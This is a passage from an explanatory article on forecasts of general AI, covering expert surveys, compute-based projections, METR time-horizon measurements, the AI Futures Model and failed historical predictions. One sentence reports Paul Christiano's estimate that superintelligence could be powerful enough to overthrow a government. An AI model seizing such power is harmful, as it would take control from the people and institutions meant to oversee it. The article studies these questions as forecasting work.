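- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this definition hard to satisfy. A system that could replace excellent lawyers, accountants and engineers would still fall short if it did badly at one other desk job. But the definition is easier to meet than HLMI in other ways, since the system needn't do physical work and may cost more than a person. A footnote in the same post summarizes the requirement differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be a much higher bar than the 90th percentile.

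Definitions also differ on whether a system must be able to do physical work. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, a long-running question about general AI has required one system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a detailed model car when given a suitable robot body. The LEAP definition doesn't require a system to handle physical objects, but a system that could assemble the car might still be unable to do a lawyer's work.

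The median expert on the panel gave general AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that general AI doesn't arrive this century, so it is earlier than the date by which experts think general AI is as likely as not. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough estimate of that date:

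- chance by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- chance by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- chance by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

A straight line between 40% in 2050 and 60% in 2065 reaches 50% around 2057, but this is only an illustration, since the chance may not rise in a straight line. Multiplying the median answers on whether and when general AI will arrive also may not give the median of the combined forecast. The panellist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other, and people who doubt that general AI will arrive may also expect it later if it does.

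Strictly speaking, panellists were forecasting whether most of the panel would agree that general AI exists. That agreement could come long after general AI does, and Chen and colleagues' argument that language models already have general intelligence suggests that disputes over whether it exists can last. An advantage of the method is that the institute can eventually check the forecasts by asking the panel.

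Asking panellists to predict the panel's choices can also be confusing, and it caused a problem in an earlier wave of the survey. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. It then reported the answers as if they were the chances of each scenario. Suppose a panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. That panellist should answer 20% for the rapid scenario, despite giving it no chance of happening.

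Readers pointed out this error in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the blogger titotal published a full explanation. The institute revised the post and its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In Wave 8, the institute asked for the probability that a majority would agree. This avoids the error, but the answers are still forecasts of what the panel will think.

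The institute also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The question uses a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers changed by less than a point.

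In 2026, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, much higher than the roughly 20% chance of general AI by 2039 calculated above. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but experts seem to think AI could matter as much as agriculture before it meets the panel's definition of general AI.

### People who expect it much sooner

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. It defined general AI more loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said such a system already existed. Another 24.3% expected one within two years, and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

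About two-thirds of the Cybernews respondents thought that general AI was here or would arrive within five years, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a one-in-five chance by 2039. The definition explains some of the gap, and the Cybernews respondents had seen AI solve famous problems in September and October. But 103 researchers is a small sample. Slightly over half of them thought that general AI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of those who expected it within five years must have expected a breakthrough in that time.

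Some well-known individuals give even earlier dates. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a one-in-three chance that within a year AI companies on their current path would have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. This estimate assumes that nobody slows down, and Christiano wants developers to pause, so it isn't quite his overall forecast.

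The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also expects very fast progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's dates slightly earlier, based on a revised model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the project's November update under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems build better AI systems.

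In Epoch AI's conversation *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both formerly of that research group, discuss economic forces and many decentralised agents instead of a single general AI. On that view, AI might take over a great deal of work without any one system or year marking the arrival of general AI. Kokotajlo's forecasts depend heavily on how much AI can speed up its own development, but on Erdil and Barnett's view, evidence from the rest of the economy matters much more.

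The evidence in late 2026 was mixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that AI was progressing about twice as fast as before, but revenue growth was slowing. Patel and Christiano discussed why both could be happening. People who expect an intelligence explosion can give more weight to the faster progress and assume that revenue will follow. Sceptics can answer that customers would be paying much more for the models if they could really replace most workers. Slowing revenue growth supports the sceptics' view of present systems, but it is weaker evidence about next year's systems.

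In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of general AI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines general AI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks that AI is in a sense already clever enough, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but that it still gets confused, makes things up and loses track of its situation. The length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has been rising exponentially, and if the trend continued, AI would reach human level near the early end of his range.

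Alexander is most uncertain about what happens when AI does the research. The number of capable AI researchers could grow much faster than the supply of chips for their experiments, and nobody knows how that would affect progress. Alexander thinks it could stall for lack of computing power "or it could go vertical". AGI could also arrive later if better notes can't make up for AI's inability to learn on the job, or if a shortage of computing power around 2028 slows progress more than he expects. He can't resolve these questions with the available evidence, so his forecast covers a wide range.

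Alexander also separately forecasts how long AI would take to do half of all knowledge-work jobs once it could do 90% of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread in this way.

### How far to trust the answers

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and 10% in 2024, so the sample may not be representative. Grace responds in *FAQ* that a review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar recent survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50, sent reminders and kept the invitation vague so that strong views on AI risk would have less influence on who took part.

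These steps don't remove all bias, and the biases that AI Impacts has found mostly make the HLMI date too late. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts uses. It adds that the median LEAP expert expects much slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies do. Those executives have seen unreleased models, but they also have a commercial incentive to predict fast progress.

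Bias in the other direction is also possible. Sarma and colleagues point out that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it. AI Impacts can't correct for this by getting more replies, because everyone on its contact list has chosen that career.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of the survey's links to effective altruism, a movement that has put increasing effort into AI risk. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please its funders. The criticism mostly concerns answers about human extinction, and it is less clear how these links would distort the predicted dates.

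Low effort by respondents is a more serious problem. thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey* calls the 2023 results full of contradictions and doubts that respondents thought hard about their answers. Grace reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her team also asked test respondents to think aloud to find out how they understood the wording. But people can finish a survey without forecasting carefully, and this one took about 15 minutes. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is hard to explain if most respondents already had a considered view.

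Grace and colleagues accept that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting when it will arrive, especially when the date also depends on money, politics and the supply of chips. The LEAP results offer a partial check because they include superforecasters, who have proven skill at prediction. The superforecasters' median date was only three years earlier than the experts', so the experts' lack of forecasting practice doesn't seem to have shifted their dates much. This isn't strong confirmation, because superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a long record of predicting technology decades ahead.

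Grace admits that the forecasts are inconsistent, and that respondents disagree so much that individuals must be fairly inaccurate on average. She still defends asking, because a government deciding whether to regulate AI now or wait is already assuming some arrival date. She would rather it heard guesses from thousands of informed people than relied on a guess it hadn't noticed making.

The surveys are worth running, but a government should be careful about planning around 2042 or 2050. The AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in every survey since the first. If respondents had allowed properly for surprises, some of those revisions should have moved the date later. Three revisions are too few to prove a consistent error, but they give some reason to expect an earlier date again in the next survey.

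## Projections from computing power and measured progress

Some forecasters predict when general AI will arrive from measured trends rather than expert opinion. They measure how fast a quantity is growing, estimate the level that general AI would need, and calculate when the quantity will reach it. For decades they mostly used computing power, but since 2025 many have used the difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The arithmetic is easy in both cases, and most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the required level.

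### Comparing computers with brains

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the human brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers knew roughly what it does and had written programs that do something similar. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10^14. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. He was about right, since a top gaming graphics card of 2022 does nearly 10^14 arithmetic operations a second.

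In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of making this estimate. One is to count the signals that cross synapses, the connections between brain cells, and multiply by the operations a computer would need to imitate each signal:

- low estimate: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 signals a second × 1 operation = 10^13 operations a second
- high estimate: 10^15 synapses × 1 signal a second × 100 operations = 10^17 operations a second

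Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software, but he didn't estimate how hard that software would be to create. A single Nvidia H100, a chip on sale since 2022, does about 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems use, and the largest scientific computers do about ten times Carlsmith's high estimate. So developers probably had enough computing power to match the brain years ago, but still lacked the software to do it.

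### Estimating the cost of training

Ajeya Cotra, also then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate what it would cost to find that program by training a neural network. Her 2020 draft report used "biological anchors", amounts of computation that nature has spent on producing intelligence. The lowest and highest are easy to work out:

- Human lifetime: a brain doing 10^15 operations a second for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, does 10^24 operations.
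- Evolution: 10^21 small animals alive at any time, each with a nervous system doing 10^4 operations a second, do roughly 10^41 operations in a billion years.

The lifetime anchor leaves out everything evolution had already built into the newborn. The evolution anchor includes a vast amount of trial and error that engineers might avoid. The computation required could still exceed the evolution anchor, which some people treat as an upper limit because natural selection found human minds without any foresight. Evolution may have been lucky, and the anchor excludes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

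The computation in the largest training runs has grown by roughly 4.5 times a year since about 2010. At that rate, the time needed to get from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor is:

log(10^41 ÷ 10^24) ÷ log(4.5) = 17 ÷ 0.653 = 26 years

Two forecasters who expect the same growth in computing could disagree by 26 years about when general AI will arrive because they chose different anchors. Developers have already passed the lower anchor. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 operations, and few people thought it was general AI.

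Cotra gave most weight to the anchors in between. These assume a network about as capable as the brain and use the known behaviour of neural networks to estimate how much training it would need. She then projected the price of computation, how much a developer would spend and the savings from better algorithms. She put the median date for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution at about 2050.

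Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, objected in 2021 that brains and trained networks use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the framework was better at putting limits on the date than at picking one. This is a reasonable defence, though most readers remembered the median date.

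In a 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concluded that much of Cotra's framework had held up. He blamed its late date mainly on the assumption that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Later measurements on language models suggest that the computation needed falls to about a third every year. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation by a factor of 16, while falling to a third every year reduces it by a factor of about 59,000.

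Forecasters now often combine growth in computing with gains in algorithmic efficiency into one measure, called effective compute. If the computing used in training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. At that rate, crossing the gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors takes 15 years instead of 26. But this doesn't establish which anchor is right, and forecasters turned to measuring what AI systems can do partly to avoid that choice.

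### Measuring a time horizon

METR, the evaluation group, based its measure on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which took people from about a second to around 30 hours.

| Time a skilled person needs | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
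| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times as fast |

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, they defined the length as the geometric mean of the successful attempt times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and software scored the results.

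Next comes the curve. For each agent, METR fits a formula that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. In one form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as *h*, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. An agent with a one-hour horizon should then succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

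The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date on a scale where every doubling has the same height. A straight line means steady exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the line showed a doubling every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, the horizon would pass a working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

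METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to be the time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on each two-hour task.

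### A faster trend on new tasks

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected others, for a total of 228. It then retested 14 models and found a faster recent trend.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The line since 2019 barely changed, partly because it still used the old figures for the earliest models. The later lines became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The models had not changed, so the measured speed of the trend depends partly on which tasks METR includes. Even so, the trend sped up on both sets of tasks. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus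 4.5, which came out nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or about one every 3.7 months.

The estimates for the best models were also very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Only 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the rest. In April 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave a range of 5 to 66 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. It's hard to find the task length at which an agent fails half the time if it rarely fails any task on the test. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

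METR responded with a harder set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At the original seven-month rate, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by then.

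### From 27 hours to a year of work

The time until the horizon reaches some target is the number of doublings still needed, multiplied by the doubling time. From 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) = 6.2 doublings

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

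Counting from November 2026, the horizon would reach a working year around September 2028 at the faster rate and around June 2030 at the slower one.

On either date, an agent would still fail half of the year-long tasks, so neither should be read as the arrival of general AI. If the 80% horizon stayed a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, reaching 80% success on those tasks would take another 2.3 doublings, or 8 months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower.

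The subject matter is narrow as well. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the group's method, with less detailed data, to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten, so a single system could have a horizon of a year in programming and a few hours in some other job.

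Nobody knows what horizon would amount to general AI, or whether any would. A baker's year consists of thousands of short tasks rather than one well-specified 2,000-hour task, and much of the skill is in noticing which one matters this morning and remembering what went wrong last month. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up. That rule is sensible for measuring difficulty, but it leaves out much of what makes a job hard to automate.

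### Clean tasks and messy work

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, responds to the many people who use the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. His main objection is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. They come with clear instructions and everything needed to finish them, and a computer can score the result, while most paid work has none of these advantages.

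Kwa and colleagues partly anticipated this criticism. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working or whether resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their scores improved at about the same rate on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. If that is also true of real jobs, messiness only delays the trend. If the horizon on real work were ten times shorter, it would need 3.3 more doublings to catch up, which would take about a year if each doubling takes 3.6 months and nearly two years if each takes seven. But even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically, so the result is weak evidence about work that computers can't score.

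How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. Kwa and colleagues gave agents and people some jobs from METR's own software projects, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR bases its task lengths on the times of people new to the task, so a 27-hour task might take someone who knows the project between 1.5 and 5.5 hours.

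AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed internal research tasks without help.

| Human work the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a METR-style curve to the October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, roughly a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Context alone could explain a gap this large if OpenAI judged task length by how long its own researchers would take. The success rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

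The writer Ramez Naam thinks the problem is more serious. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about 9 minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam grants that steady doubling would soon close even a hundredfold gap, but says the gap is widening because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

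The choice of success rate explains much of this. The same kind of curve fitted to OpenAI's March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, so by October it had grown 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These are rough calculations from two bands of tasks, and the 80% points lie well outside those bands. But they suggest that OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks while still failing at nearly as many short ones. The improvement helps people who can check and discard bad attempts, but the failures matter more to anyone who wants to hand over a job without checking the result.

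*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a milder estimate of the gap. It puts the 50% horizon on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies at a half or a third of the METR figure, and suggests that the gap isn't growing quickly. It also estimates that the horizon is about 20 times as long as METR's on large software tasks whose results can be checked easily and at little expense. If both estimates are right, the same agent's horizon can vary by a factor of 40 to 60 within software tasks alone, depending on how easily it can check its work. Redwood had expected easy checking to make only a fourfold difference.

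Reinforcement learning on checkable problems helps explain this pattern, as does an agent's ability to test its own program and keep trying until it passes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems which the models attempted without external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models arrived, too few to rule out a speed-up there, so it says the speed-up it found may be limited to checkable work.

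METR's November tests support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two of the best available, on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

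METR has a long series of measurements for checkable work but hardly any for judgement, too few to fit a doubling time. Defenders of the trend may still be right that judgement will follow checkable skill after a delay, as many abilities have before.

### What the vertical axis measures

In *General capability* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis objects to extrapolation on more basic grounds. Lewis argues that to judge whether AI is speeding up, forecasters need a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. No such scale exists for AI ability. Benchmark scores usually rank models correctly, but they don't measure how much better one model is than another. For some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally would matter far more than any later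 improvement.

Nobody has shown that hours, the unit on METR's graph, are a good scale for ability. They are a good scale for the length of tasks, because two hours are always twice as long as one. But going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks might require much more new skill than going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks, or much less.

A forecaster can predict when a trend will cross some level without a perfect scale, as long as the trend continues for long enough. Sales of a product, for example, can follow a predictable curve even if nobody can say how much each sale affects human happiness. METR reports that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth in hours or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. This supports short extrapolations. But Lewis's objection is hard to dismiss for a target 74 times as long as anything METR has measured,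 because that forecast depends on how difficult the next six doublings are compared with the previous ones.

METR will also find it harder to check whether the line stays straight. The post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist labour and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Doing the same for 2,000-hour tasks would take 200,000 hours, or a hundred working years. The timing would also take at least a year, and at the latest rate the horizon would grow tenfold in that time. METR can't measure a one-year horizon the way it measured a one-hour horizon, so it would have to rely on estimated times or a different kind of test.

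Saturation also makes it harder to judge the limits of AI. People can conclude from a failed test that a model lacks some ability, but once it passes every available test, they know only that its ability lies somewhere above what the tests measure. That result is consistent both with AI being close to general and with the tests never having covered what matters.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project combines compute and time horizons in one simulation. It forecasts effective compute from inputs that include the growth of computing for training and experiments, the number of human researchers and the rate at which their work improves algorithms. The simulation then needs an estimate of how much effective compute a particular milestone requires.

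The first milestone in the AI Futures Project's model is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used METR's data on time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require. It related past AI models' effective compute to their time horizons, then extended that relationship to the horizon the AI Futures Project thought an automated coder would need. In the simulation, better algorithms arrive faster as AI takes over more coding and research.

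By August 2026 the AI Futures Project itself said this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People disagree strongly about whether successive doublings get easier. Managing a two-year project takes few skills beyond those needed for a one-year project, which suggests that later doublings might need less new ability. But long projects depend on judgement and memory, which could make later doublings harder.

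A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the next doubling from 27 hours takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes the same time as the one before it, 10% less, or 10% more.

| Length of each further doubling | Time to 1 working year | Time to 100 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter each time | 17 months | 27 months |
| Always the same | 22 months | 46 months |
| 10% longer each time | 29 months | 87 months |

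The answers range from under a year and a half to more than seven years, and a few years of noisy data can't easily show whether the doubling time is changing by 10% with each doubling or not at all. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. The real model ties doublings to effective compute instead of the calendar, but it has the same problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that this one setting, the change from one doubling to the next, could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

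The same note also argues that the AI Futures Model's 33 adjustable settings make it hard to understand and easy to fit too closely to past data. The note's own model has 8 settings and projects that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The note acknowledges that the larger model is an attempt to represent a complicated process in detail. A simpler model has fewer places where mistakes could go unnoticed, but it can still be wrong because of something it leaves out.

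Because time horizons have weaknesses, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which it prefers, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The method assumes that the gain, which is the uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Engineers who now work 1.5 times as fast would therefore go on to work twice as fast, then three times and then five times. The forecaster extends this trend until it reaches the uplift expected of an automated coder. This avoids converting hours on a test into usefulness at work, but it depends on knowing the present uplift, which companies often estimate by asking their own engineers.

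### The forecasts of November 2026

The project moved its published dates earlier during 2026. Its two later milestones are a superhuman AI researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, and a top-expert-dominating AI, which would beat the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| Forecast published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
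| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors expected it in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the others come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). The last of the three milestones is the closest to general AI, though it sets a higher standard than most definitions because it compares the system with top experts.

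The November change came mostly from one document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Three months earlier, their model had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

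They dealt with the surprise by running the model many times, keeping only the simulated histories in which AI multiplied the pace by 1.7 in November, and checking when a superhuman AI researcher arrived in those. The median was February 2027. Requiring the histories to match an estimate for May as well gave a later date. They also tried simpler extrapolations, with these results:

- recent improvement in AI systems' research judgement: July or September 2027
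- the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated: late 2027
- AI company staff's own reports of how much faster they work: mid-2028

Lifland and colleagues treat the rough agreement as support for 2027. It is some support, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several rely on Anthropic's measurements or its staff's reports, so an error in those would shift several dates together. The filtered result is also weak because it relies on histories with unusual combinations of settings, since the model gave the observation less than a 4% chance. Filtering can't correct a mistake in the model's structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for why the observation was so unlikely under the model but said they couldn't reach strong conclusions.

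METR's estimate is uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration.

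Even people who take the report seriously disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that the report should have surprised forecasters less than it did, because the companies had already been describing their progress. That estimate seems more reasonable than treating 2027 as the expected outcome. One redacted study, based on 11 weeks inside one company, makes a date in 2027 plausible but doesn't support a firm forecast.

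### How the trends could break

All of these projections assume that the inputs keep growing. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more computation each year. For the computation used in each training run to grow 4.5-fold a year, spending per run must then grow about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a run that cost $1 billion would lead to one costing more than $100 billion four years later. Investors might pay for that if revenue grew nearly as fast, but few companies could afford many further increases. Developers also need electricity, and new power stations and grid connections often take longer to build than the data centres they supply.

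The AI Futures Project expects growth in both compute and human labour to slow in later years, which is one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated from a doubling time of 170 days and projected that agents would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in about four years. It expressed little confidence in the result, partly because compute growth would probably start to slow near the end of that period, so the trend could hold for several years and still fail just before reaching that level.

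Part of the recent speed-up may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, argues that progress will probably slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of spending on compute. Raising that share from 1% to 50% gives reinforcement learning 50 times as much compute, even if the total stays the same. A developer can't repeat this, because the share can't go above 100%, so compute for reinforcement learning can then grow only about as fast as total compute. The post predicted the slowdown for 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of it yet.

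Companies or governments could also slow development on purpose. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast for 2027 that nobody does so to any great extent, and they call for a pause or a substantially slower pace. If AI companies took that advice, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive later than 2027 even if the rest of the model were right.

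## How past and recent forecasts turned out

People have been predicting general AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. The early predictions, mostly from founders of the field, gave dates that were decades too early. Since about 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it, at least on tests and in mathematics.

### Predictions from 1957 to 1988

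Herbert Simon made the best-known early predictions in a November 1957 speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs.

The chess and theorem forecasts both came true about 30 years late. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. A fair date for the theorem is 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s.

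| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not yet |
| I. J. Good, 1965: an "ultraintelligent machine" is more likely than not | 2000 | Not yet |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 | Not by then |
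| Minsky, 1970: a machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Not by then |
| Hans Moravec, 1988: computers will have humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Not by then |

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists all of these and many later predictions that also failed. Minsky's 1970 prediction comes from a magazine article, and he later said the magazine had misquoted him. If Chen and colleagues are right that language models already have general intelligence, Minsky's prediction came true about 45 years late.

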